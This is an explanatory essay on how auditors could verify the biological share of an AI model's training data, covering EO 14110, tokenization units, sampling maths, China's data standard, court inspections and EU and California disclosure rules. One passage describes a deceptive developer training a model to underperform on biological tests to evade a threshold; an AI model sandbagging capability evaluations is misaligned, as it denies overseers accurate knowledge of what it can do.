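# Verifying the composition of AI training data for regulation

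## Rules that classify AI models by their training data

Verifying the composition of a model's training data means establishing, from outside the organisation that built the model, what kinds of data it learned from and in what proportions. A regulator needs to do this whenever a rule treats models differently according to their training data. The best-known such rule is in US Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning DNA, RNA or protein sequences written as strings of letters, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

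Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the reports had to cover current and planned training, the security around it, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions. The order defines "model weight", "floating-point operation" and "omics", but not "primarily". The natural reading is more than half, but the order doesn't specify a unit, and the same data can give different fractions in bytes, tokens or records.

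### What happens in training

The developer, here the organisation that trains a model and makes claims about its data, first assembles a corpus, which is all the data used to train the model. Software splits the corpus into tokens, the units the model processes. A token is usually a word or part of one in English text, and may be a single nucleotide or a short group of them in DNA. The training program then hides some tokens (often just the next one in each sequence), compares the model's predictions with the real tokens, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It repeats this for many batches of data and occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

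Training produces a file of weights that contains no list of the training data. An auditor (a regulator, or a third party checking the developer's claims) can therefore have the complete model and still not know the biological share, meaning the fraction of the training data, in some stated unit, that is biological sequence data.

A training program processes a biological sequence like any other string of characters. DNA is written with four letters and proteins with twenty, one for each standard amino acid. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that roughly seven billion protein sequences were publicly available, most of them inferred by translating DNA or RNA. Many biological models use the transformer, the same architecture as chatbots, so a model's architecture is a poor guide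 to its training data.

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For a transformer the usual estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

For example, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, has 100 billion weights and was trained on a trillion protein tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate agrees with Epoch AI's figure and is six times the order's biological threshold.

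The same model shows why the clause's compute condition is much easier to check than its data condition. It was trained on 768 Nvidia chips from January 18 to June 30, 2023. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates can calculate an upper limit on the compute, but can't tell from those figures what kind of data was used, because a trillion amino acids and a trillion pieces of English words would have kept the chips about equally busy.

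### Why the biological threshold was lower

The clause gives no reason for the factor of a thousand, but the small size of biological models in 2023 provides one. Leading models such as Meta's ESM2-15B took 10^22 FLOP or somewhat more to train. Epoch AI identified xTrimoPGLM-100B as well over 10^23 FLOP and found more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of that threshold. A single threshold at 10^26 FLOP would have missed all of them.

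Regulators had reason to care about small models anyway. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how someone could use biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous sequence just enough to avoid matching the lists used to screen DNA orders. A biology-only model may plausibly gain these capabilities with far less compute than a general-purpose one.

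The largest biological model by training compute is now Evo 2, a DNA model released in February 2025. It has fewer weights (40 billion) than xTrimoPGLM-100B but took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. That is more than twenty times the old biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP but still far below 10^26. A 2026 Epoch AI survey of 1,196 biological models suggests that progress in the field depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute. If so, the 10^23 threshold was always a rough proxy for risk, and the part of the clause about data was more closely related to the risk than the part about compute.

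### What is in force in December 2026

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No rule known to be in force in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China sets a threshold for AI models based on the category of their training data.

There is good evidence that no US federal rule classifies AI models by their training data. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated on November 16, reports that Congress has enacted no law giving broad regulatory authority over AI, either in general or in biology. The White House issued two biosecurity policies in 2026, but they cover high-risk life-sciences research and synthetic DNA. The July policy on life-sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, including model development, unless an "entity of concern" takes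 part. The November policy on synthetic DNA imposes duties on the companies that make DNA and on their customers. For AI models themselves, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409 of 2026 as broadly continuing a voluntary approach. At the state level, the frontier-safety laws of California and New York use compute and the developer's revenue as criteria.

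The evidence on the UK is thinner. The *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026) mapped 14 American and 4 British instruments and found that governance in both countries mostly applies after a model has produced its output, for instance when somebody orders DNA. It also found no equivalent replacement for the revoked order. The paper came out of a three-day hackathon, so it deserves modest weight. It does not cover China, where the absence of a rule that classifies models by their training data is less well established.

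The bills now before Congress would not bring the category back. The most developed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry. It covers "foundation models" above 10^26 operations, and counts the compute of later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) towards the total. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons, but its only requirement about data is that a foundation model must have trained on "a broad data set". Unlike the 2023 clause, the bill might therefore exclude a model because it was trained only on genomes.

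The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer House draft from June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill for models with "the most advanced capabilities" but had not published any text.

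That same month OpenAI endorsed three bills on AI and biological threats, which Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) names. From the headlines one might expect rules for biological models. In fact all three bills concern data and measurement:

- The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* would fund a central resource, run by a national laboratory, through which researchers could reach biological datasets.
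- The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for biological datasets that come out of federally funded research.
- The SCALE Biology Act would set up a measurement programme for engineering biology at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 8981, Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026).

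Standard formats and metadata might one day help an auditor recognise public biological data in a corpus. But none of the three bills classifies models. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement that leading companies bring in independent evaluators.

The EU's AI Act is the closest current rule to one that classifies models by their training data. It puts duties on general-purpose models, which European Commission guidelines from July 2025 identify as those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is the same as in the old American clause, but the second condition concerns a model's outputs rather than its training data. The test is only indicative. A model that meets it still falls outside the category if it has a narrow range of uses, as the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines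 on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains.

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) examines whether the European Commission's guidelines cover ESM3-large, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. The model is well above the compute threshold, but whether it "generates language" depends on whether strings of amino acids count as language. Hopkins argues that the guidelines, on their face, exclude such models, and sees two ways to include them. The Commission could declare that biological languages qualify, or it could use paragraph 20 of the guidelines, which admits a model that fails the test but "exceptionally, displays significant generality" across a wide range of tasks. The first option seems hard to justify, since the guidelines' own examples involve natural language. The second is already available but requires a separate argument for each model.

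The EU AI Act mentions biological sequences among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but those criteria apply only to models that already count as general-purpose. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 aimed to simplify the Act and reduce its overlap with other laws. In October, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* still placed the duty to assess biological risk on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

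The American clause is no longer in force and nobody has copied it, but its approach survives in a proposal from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Center wants the US government's AI testing centre to evaluate a very small number of biological models, a class it defines as models "trained primarily on biological data". Like the 2023 clause, the proposal does not define "primarily". Some developers also make claims about what they left out. Epoch AI notes that the developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data. Any rule that gave credit for such filtering would require someone to confirm that these sequences made up close to none of the data, which is a different task from confirming that biological data made up most of it.

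### What an auditor may be allowed to see

How well anyone can check such claims depends first on access.

| Access | What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The chance to send inputs and read outputs | Tests of biological ability; rough estimates of the data mixture |
| Weights | A copy of the model to run and inspect | The exact probability the model gives to any sequence, and so sharper statistical tests |
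| Records | Logs, code, settings and contracts from development | A check of the developer's account against its own paperwork |
| Corpus | The data files | A direct count of the biological share |
| Presence during training | Checkpoints or signed evidence, collected as the run proceeds | A link between a particular corpus and a particular model |

These kinds of access are not cumulative. An auditor with the corpus can measure its contents exactly and still not know whether the model on sale was trained on that corpus and nothing else. An auditor with only the weights is certain to have the right model but has no training data to examine.

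A 2025 US bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The FRONTIER Act, another US bill, would license private organisations to assess developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI. Hardly any developers of biological models meet those financial thresholds, and universities produce most of the documented models.

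Many of those academic models are already fairly open. In the Epoch AI survey, developers had shared the training data for 46 percent of the models and the weights for 23 percent, while under 4 percent were available only through queries. These figures are approximate because software extracted most of them from papers and people checked only a small part. The survey had little information on what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build in-house, where an auditor would be most likely to need legal powers.

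About one in five of the surveyed models were built on another developer's model, and 58 of these use Meta's ESM-2 family of protein models. To establish the share of biological data in a fine-tuned model's training, an auditor has to account for two corpora, often from two organisations, and the second developer may know very little about the first one's data.

### Three kinds of developer

An honest developer can still miscount its training data. Its staff might count sequences when the rule is written in terms of tokens, forget a fine-tuning dataset, or miss the genome files in a large web scrape. Because the records exist and the corpus is intact, a competent recount will correct the error.

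A careless developer has no reliable figure for an auditor to check. Its engineers may have changed the data mixture halfway through the training run without recording the change, or someone may have deleted the processed files to save storage. Even if the developer cooperates fully, it may be unable to produce the corpus. The auditor then has to work from whatever survives, which may be only the model.

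A deceptive developer knows the true share and reports a different one. It can hand over a doctored corpus, leave a whole stage of training out of the records, or train the finished model to do badly on biological tests. It can also read the literature on auditing, so a method that works on cooperative developers may fail on a deceptive one once its details are public. If an auditor finds a discrepancy, that alone will rarely show whether the developer lied or made a mistake.

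How a developer could gain by misreporting its training data depends on the rule. Under the 2023 clause, a developer gained by understating its biological data. Under a rule that exempts narrow models, as the EU guidelines do, a developer could gain by claiming that a model trained on mixed data was trained only on biological data. An auditor would then have to look for undisclosed English text instead of undisclosed protein data.

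## Measuring the biological share when the auditor can open the corpus

Suppose a developer gives the auditor full access: the processed data files, the code that reads them, and the settings that control how often the training program draws on each file. Measuring the biological share is then mostly a matter of counting, but reasonable choices about what to count can put the same corpus above or below one half.

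### The choice of unit

A corpus might contain one trillion tokens of English text, at about four bytes per token, and 1.2 trillion nucleotides of DNA, at one byte each in an ordinary text file.

| Unit | Text | DNA | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, one nucleotide per token | 1.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 55% |
| Bytes, in plain text files | 4.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 23% |
| Tokens, six nucleotides per token | 1.0 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 17% |
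| Bytes, with DNA packed at two bits per nucleotide | 4.0 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 7% |

The data are the same in every row, but only the top row makes the corpus "primarily" biological. The tokenizer, the software that cuts data into tokens, can change the share by a factor of three. If the groups of six letters overlap, each starting one letter after the previous one, the DNA again comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens and the share returns to 55 percent.

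Proteins raise the same problem. The *ProtTrans* (2020) project, which trained language models on proteins, counted 393 billion tokens in BFD, a large protein database, using one token per amino acid. Using one token per protein domain (the compact units that make up many proteins) would have cut that count roughly 100-fold.

A good argument for counting tokens is that, by the usual estimate of training compute, every token takes the same amount of compute, whatever it represents, so the biological share of tokens is also the share of compute used on biology. But the developer chooses the tokenizer, and could choose one that brings the share below the threshold. Byte counts don't depend on the tokenizer, and a rule can prevent developers from manipulating them by packing the data differently if it fixes the encoding at one byte per nucleotide or amino acid. Bytes in a fixed encoding therefore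 look like the better choice for a rule that has to be enforced. The threshold would have to be much lower than one half, though, because with the figures above, a model that used exactly half its compute on nucleotides tokenized one at a time would have a biological share of only 20 percent in bytes.

A reported token count may or may not include padding, the blank tokens that some training programs add to shorter sequences so that all sequences in a batch have the same length. *C3P* (2026), which describes a model of bacterial gene regulation, counts every training example at the maximum length of 300 letters. In *HyPLM Technical Report*, Lin, Zhou and Zhou (2026) compare their protein model with earlier ones and mark one published token count, 2.5 trillion, as an upper bound because it includes padding. They also report that padding would fill 42 percent of a typical batch when their finished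 model processes proteins.

Counting padding can change the measured biological share enough to matter. If a corpus contains 0.6 trillion amino acids, each counted as one token, and one trillion tokens of tightly packed text, the biological share is 37.5 percent. If padding makes up 42 percent of the protein tokens and the auditor counts it, the share rises to 51 percent.

### Repeated passes, stages and inherited data

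A corpus on disk is also not quite what the model learned from, because training programs read some files several times and others only in part. The figure that matters for a rule about training is therefore

biological share = (biological tokens × passes over them) ÷ (all tokens × passes over them),

with each dataset added up separately. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, describe a language model for science that Meta trained on a corpus of 106 billion tokens. Training ran for 450 billion tokens, or about four and a quarter passes. When every file gets the same number of passes, as it roughly would in a simple loop over the corpus, the share doesn't change. Uneven passes change it a lot. In a corpus of 80 billion text tokens and 20 billion protein tokens, the biological share on disk is 20 percent. If the program reads the text once and the proteins five times, the model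 processes 100 billion protein tokens out of 180 billion, which is 56 percent.

An auditor who counts files and ignores the sampling settings will get the biological share wrong. These settings can be subtle. For example, Lin, Zhou and Zhou sampled sequences in proportion to their length, so sequences from environmental samples and archives supplied about 80 percent of the training tokens.

Most developers also train in stages. Lin, Zhou and Zhou used 713 billion tokens for the main stage and 13 billion for another that taught the model longer proteins and some facts about protein structure. Both stages are biological, so the biological share is the same whether or not an auditor adds them up. But adding up the stages greatly changes the share when someone trains a general language model further on biology.

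In *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing model on a biological corpus of 52.6 billion tokens. The extra training more than doubled the model's overall score on their own set of biology tests and left its general language ability nearly intact. Suppose the original model had been trained on five trillion tokens of ordinary text. The biological stage would then make up about 1 percent of the new model's total training data, yet account for most of the difference between the two models.

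When a model is built on another model, the question arises whether to count the parent model's training. DPLM-650M, a protein model, continues the training of Meta's ESM-2. Its own stage took 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP, according to Lin, Zhou and Zhou, but the total including the parent model is 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, eleven times as much. C3P builds on ESM-2 less directly, taking as its input 26 million protein descriptions that a small ESM-2 model had computed beforehand. The C3P compute figures include the computation of those descriptions, but a token count of C3P's own training data would leave out the data ESM-2 learned from.

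A rule that applies the same scope to both compute and data, whether the last stage or the whole history, can miss a large model fine-tuned on biological data. Suppose a text model took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and a second developer fine-tunes it on proteins with another 10^22 FLOP. In the last stage, the data are entirely biological, but the compute is below the old threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Over the whole history, the compute is above the threshold, but only 3 percent of it was used on biological data. A rule that counted compute over the whole history and data from only the last stage would cover this model, but it would also cover any large chatbot fine-tuned on a few thousand proteins.

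### What counts as biological

The 2023 clause was about sequence data, which on the narrowest reading means only the letters of DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Training data mix these letters with other material. In Galactica's corpus, an entry from the protein database UniProt lists the amino acids of a collagen protein, followed by its gene, organism, function in cartilage and a list of features. An auditor would count only the amino acids on the narrow reading, but the whole entry on a wider one.

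Taylor and colleagues made the narrow count easy, because they placed special markers around the protein and DNA sequences they had identified and gave each letter its own token. Sequences quoted in scientific papers are harder to count. Papers made up 83 percent of the Galactica corpus, and some molecular biology papers print stretches of sequence in the running text. To find them, an auditor needs a program that recognises runs of the right letters above a minimum length, since "CAT" and "GAG" are English words as well as valid pieces of DNA. These quotations probably add little to the total in a general corpus, but a rule should still specify whether they count.

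*TheBioCollection* shows how far the two readings can differ. Seo and colleagues turned entries from public databases on small molecules, proteins, genes and cells into prose for training language models. The prose contains tagged sequences, along with descriptions of measured and computed properties, such as how a protein folds, which regions cross a cell membrane, and what proportion of a stretch of DNA consists of the letters G and C. An auditor could count all 52.6 billion tokens as biological, or only the letters between the protein, DNA and RNA tags, which must be fewer. The collection also includes small molecules written as strings of letters and symbols, which are not DNA, RNA or protein.

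The published total of 52.6 billion isn't the right denominator either. It leaves out the papers from PubMed, bioRxiv and medRxiv that Seo and colleagues also trained on, and they added a limited amount of web text. An auditor who took the published total as the size of the corpus would overstate the biological share.

A protein structure is a set of positions in space, so on a literal reading it isn't sequence data. Epoch AI uses a much wider category for its database of biological models, which includes structures, measurements of how well mutated proteins work, data on pathogenicity and data on individual cells. Software can also turn structures into letters. In their later training stage, Lin, Zhou and Zhou used a code that describes the local shape of a protein as a string of letters, and trained the model to predict that string from the amino acids. A count of input tokens would miss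 these structures because they were used only as the answers the model had to predict.

Because AI can generate biological data, a rule has to define "biological" by either form or origin. By 2024, Epoch AI found, the two main databases of predicted protein structures held 772 million and 214 million entries, against about 213,000 structures from experiments. Models can also write new protein sequences. If "biological" means that a sequence comes from a living thing, a developer could replace natural proteins with close imitations and report a lower share, and an auditor would have a hard time proving otherwise from the letters alone. If it means any string written in the alphabet of nucleotides or amino acids, the origin doesn't matter and the auditor can check the claim from the files. That definition would count even a file of random A, C, G and T as biological, but it's easier to enforce,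 and a developer has little reason to waste compute on random letters unless a rule rewards a high share.

### The gap for mixed models

Even with the definitions settled, one half may not be a sensible cutoff. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that a model could learn from a great deal of biological data and still not be "primarily" biological, and gave Galactica-120B as an example. That model has 120 billion weights and was trained on 450 billion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the old biological threshold. But databases of every kind, including UniProt, supplied only 2 percent of its corpus, so the clause did not cover it.

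Galactica is a rather weak example of the danger, because two percent of its compute is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the clause's threshold for a purely biological model. The danger is clearer with larger models. Epoch AI estimated that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens. If 10 percent of them are biological, the developer has used about 10^24 FLOP on biology. This is ten times the old threshold, and more than the 6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that the clause plainly covered. Neither the clause nor the general threshold would have applied to the mixed model, since biology is a minority of its data and its total compute is below 10^26 FLOP.

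Such a model would even have room for every known protein. The 2.6 billion sequences that Lin, Zhou and Zhou used average about 250 amino acids in length. At that length, the roughly seven billion protein sequences in public databases come to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 18 percent of ten trillion.

A developer could also avoid the category deliberately. Adding slightly more than a trillion tokens of text to the trillion protein tokens used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B would have brought the biological share below one half. The model would have been trained on the same proteins, and the developer would have paid for twice the compute, but the total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would still have been about eighty times less than the general threshold.

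The diluted model would not necessarily be as capable in biology. Epoch AI says only that mixed models "may match or exceed" smaller models trained on biology alone. Seo and colleagues offer some support, since their model improved at biology while keeping nearly all of its ability with ordinary language. But they tested one model of modest size, mostly on question-and-answer tasks rather than the design work that worries biosecurity specialists.

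One fix is to limit the compute spent on biological tokens, wherever they occur, instead of their share of the corpus. Adding other text would then not help a developer avoid the limit, because it would not reduce the biological compute. But a model could reach the limit with a very small share of biological data. In the model with ten trillion tokens and 10^25 FLOP, each token takes 10^12 FLOP, so 100 billion biological tokens, or 1 percent of the corpus, would be enough to reach 10^23 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP on the same number of tokens, 0.1 percent would be enough. A regulator would have to either raise the limit or accept that it covers many general-purpose models, and auditors would have to measure very small shares, which is difficult.

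### Estimating the share from a sample

A program can label every token in a corpus as biological or not, but somebody has to check the labels, and nobody can read ten trillion tokens. The auditor can instead draw tokens at random and examine those. The number of draws needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²,

where p is the true share, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. Near one half, a margin of one percentage point takes 9,604 draws. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 9,600 draws serve for a billion tokens or for ten trillion. When the share is far from the line the auditor needs much less. About 384 draws give a margin of five points, which is plenty for telling 70 percent from 50.

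The auditor has to sample tokens, not documents. Suppose a corpus has a million web pages of 1,000 tokens each and 1,000 bacterial genomes of five million nucleotides each. The genomes supply five billion of the six billion tokens, or 83 percent. But they are only one record in a thousand, so an auditor who samples 9,600 records at random will find about ten genomes and report a share of 0.1 percent. Short proteins cause the opposite error, because a corpus can hold many of them in few tokens. To avoid both errors, the auditor can choose random positions in the whole corpus, as if all the files were joined end to end, and read enough of the surrounding text to classify the token at each position. A file's chance of selection is then proportional to its length. If the program made several passes over a file, its weight increases accordingly.

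The draws also have to be independent. Taking 96 tokens from each of 100 files is quicker, but neighbouring tokens in a genome are all biological, so the extra 95 from each file add almost nothing. The auditor would have 9,600 labels but the precision of only about 100 independent draws, a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

An auditor can legitimately sample less when part of the corpus can be counted exactly. Developers usually keep datasets from different sources in separate folders, and some of these are easy to count. If the auditor has established what 90 percent of the tokens are, only the remaining tenth needs sampling. About 96 draws give a margin of ten percentage points within that tenth, or one point across the whole corpus. This relies on the counted folders containing what their names suggest, so a careful auditor also draws some samples from them.

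Next comes the error in the labels themselves. Suppose the auditor's classifier recognises 95 percent of biological tokens (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99 percent of the rest (its specificity). With a true share of 50 percent, it labels 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 48 percent of the tokens as biological. Read literally, that puts the model below the line. The correction runs the sum backwards:

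true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.48 − 0.01) ÷ 0.94 = 0.50.

Epidemiologists correct disease surveys for imperfect tests in the same way. The corrected share is accurate only if the two error rates are, and the auditor has to measure those on hand-labelled tokens. If the sensitivity were 90 percent, the same observation of 48 percent would imply a true share of about 53 percent. A deceptive developer can exploit this by storing sequences in a form that the classifier seldom met in testing, for example with other letters in place of the usual four. The measured sensitivity then no longer applies, and the auditor can't discover this from any formula. The best protection is to read a random sample of the tokens labelled "not biological".

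Classifier errors matter most when the biological share is small. At a true share of 1 percent, the same classifier labels 1.94 percent of the corpus as biological, and about half of those labels are wrong. If the auditor assumes the specificity is 98.5 percent when it is 99 percent, the corrected estimate drops from 1 percent to under half a percent. Compliance with a limit on total biological compute would often depend on differences of about this size.

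Sampling cannot confirm that a developer left certain sequences out, as the developers of Evo 2 did with some viruses. If 9,600 draws turn up no viral sequence, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that viruses make up less than about 0.03 percent of the tokens. A corpus of ten trillion tokens could still contain three billion viral tokens, enough for 100,000 genomes the size of a coronavirus's. To check such a claim, the auditor has to compare the whole corpus with a list of the excluded sequences, looking for near matches as well as exact ones.

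### China's sampling standard

China already has a national standard for sampling training data. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies to companies offering generative AI services to the public, and government departments and outside assessors can use it as a reference. It covers "illegal and unhealthy" content, which includes 29 kinds of risk ranging from incitement against the state to breaches of privacy, and doesn't sort models by their data.

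The checks begin before training. A company has to sample each source, such as a website or a public dataset, before collecting from it, and must not collect if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. An appendix then describes how to assess the data as a whole:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items for each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 percent must pass.
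- Keyword lists or classifiers check at least 10 percent of all the data, and at least 98 percent must pass.

The approach goes back to TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. Its central measure was the "sampling qualified rate", which AGORA's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, defines as the percentage of samples that contain none of the 31 risks the document lists.

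The hand check is statistically sound. With 4,000 independent draws, the margin of error is about 0.6 points near 96 percent and would be about 1.5 points near 50 percent, so a check of this size could settle most questions about a biological majority. The 10 percent rule helps less than its sample size suggests, because in a sample of millions of items the classifier's mistakes matter far more than sampling error, and the appendix does not correct for them. The appendix also gives no reason for the stricter pass mark, which may be there because automatic filters miss some bad data. If 4 percent of the data is bad and the filter catches half of it, 98 percent will appear to pass.

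To measure a biological share, a regulator would mainly have to change the unit that the Chinese procedure counts. The procedure counts items, so a short message weighs as much as a book. That may be acceptable for finding harmful content, but it can make proportions wildly wrong, as the bacterial genomes example shows.

The standard also has one rule directly about the mixture, which requires companies that use foreign training data to combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion. Assessors check the usage records for compliance, but the standard gives no figure for what is reasonable, so they have much the same problem as an American official interpreting "primarily". The editors of the English translation say it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers.

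### Inspections under court order

In the United States, lawyers in copyright cases have come closest to an auditor's position. In 2024 a group of authors suing OpenAI, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, reached an agreement to inspect its training data. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party do so. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California adopted the protocol, under which the inspection took place in a secure room on a computer with no network connection.

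The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The court's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets out how the publishers may inspect data that Microsoft used for post-training, the stages that adapt a model after its main training. The publishers must give five days' notice and work on a secured laptop in a room that Microsoft provides. They may ask for their own software on the laptop, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse. Searches can run around the clock. Notes may not include copied data, but they may include statistics such as the number of hits, file sizes and match scores.

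These terms would suit a measurement of the biological share quite well. The publishers want to find particular articles and have to take away evidence of each one, while an auditor needs only a few totals, which the protocol allows in notes. The order also shows the problem that arises when a model's training history is divided between companies. It covers only post-training data because Microsoft says it took no part in the other stages, which the publishers reserved the right to dispute.

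In a motion for sanctions against OpenAI filed on July 9, the News Plaintiffs (2026) give one side's account of how such an inspection can go wrong. The publishers say that they had to work in a single room in San Francisco and had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were already running. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

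The motion's central allegation concerns OpenAI's tools for searching its training data. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training datasets. The publishers say it had already run several searches for their content, and that the full picture emerged only when an OpenAI witness testified for a second time in April 2026. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

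Whoever is right, the auditor should be entitled to install its own tools and keep its own results, and should ask early what search tools the developer already has. It should also control how the sample is drawn. In the same dispute, the publishers allege that OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations because of deletions and processing errors. Those were records of the chatbot's output, not training data, but the same calculation applies to both. A developer that can choose replacements for a tenth of the sample can move an estimated share by up to ten percentage points, which would make a one-point margin of error meaningless.

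Developers can also delete files before anyone inspects them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the judge in the New York cases ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages, including some about its deletion of material obtained from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books. An auditor can't count deleted files and has to learn that they existed from correspondence or other records.

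The Chinese checks, the American inspections and every calculation in this section share a weakness because they all rely on data that the developer supplies. Microsoft had to produce its files as it kept them in the ordinary course of business, and a Chinese assessor draws 4,000 items from whatever the company presents as its training data. A developer that trained a model on 60 percent DNA could put a corpus with 10 percent DNA in the secure room, and even a faultless sample would give an estimate of 10 percent, give or take a point. Nothing in those files ties them to the model's weights, so evidence that the model learned from them has to come from the training run.

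## Developers' declarations and provenance logs

Developers know what data went into their models, and their own account is the easiest evidence to obtain about a training run. These accounts range from a public form with a few ticked boxes to a detailed log signed at the end of the run. An auditor has to take all of them partly on trust, but a detailed account gives the auditor many more facts to check against each other.

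### Public summaries in Europe and California

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training and sorts the data into text, images, audio, video and "other". For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. The developer may instead give an approximate size in another unit.

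The form has no box for biological sequences. A developer could reasonably count them as text, since they are strings of letters, or as "other". If they are counted as text, the text total includes them without showing how many there are. The developer must also describe the types of content, but the form's examples for text, such as fiction, scientific text and source code, don't include sequences. If they are counted as "other", the developer must give their approximate size, but an auditor also needs the amount of text to calculate the biological share, and the form records that only as a broad range. For example, if a developer reports one trillion amino acids under "other", at one token each, and ticks the middle box for text, the biological share could be anywhere from 9 percent to 99.9 percent.

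The same choice affects which datasets the developer has to name. The form requires developers to list "large" public datasets, those that make up more than 3 percent of the public data of their type. Suppose a model was trained on ten trillion tokens from public datasets, and its developer counted proteins as text. A protein database of up to 300 billion tokens could then go unnamed. At 10^12 FLOP per token, as in the earlier example of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, training on 300 billion protein tokens would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the old American threshold. If the developer counted proteins as "other" instead, the same database would probably be well over 3 percent of its type, and the developer would have to name it.

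The declarations also omit other information an auditor would want. Developers report dataset sizes after processing but before training, so a dataset used five times in training counts once. They do not have to name private datasets from third parties unless these are publicly known. A developer that modifies another company's model names that model but reports only the data used for the modification, so an auditor has to look for the original training data in the other company's summary.

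The Commission left out the proportions to protect trade secrets. Under its notice, developers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the European policy group Open Future, which had proposed precise figures for size and composition, criticised the broad ranges.

The State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), usually called AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians. Since it is not limited to general-purpose models, it could cover a protein generator that falls outside the EU's category. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the summary includes the datasets' sources or owners, the types of data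 points, and the number of data points, which "may be in general ranges". Conventus Law points out that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism.

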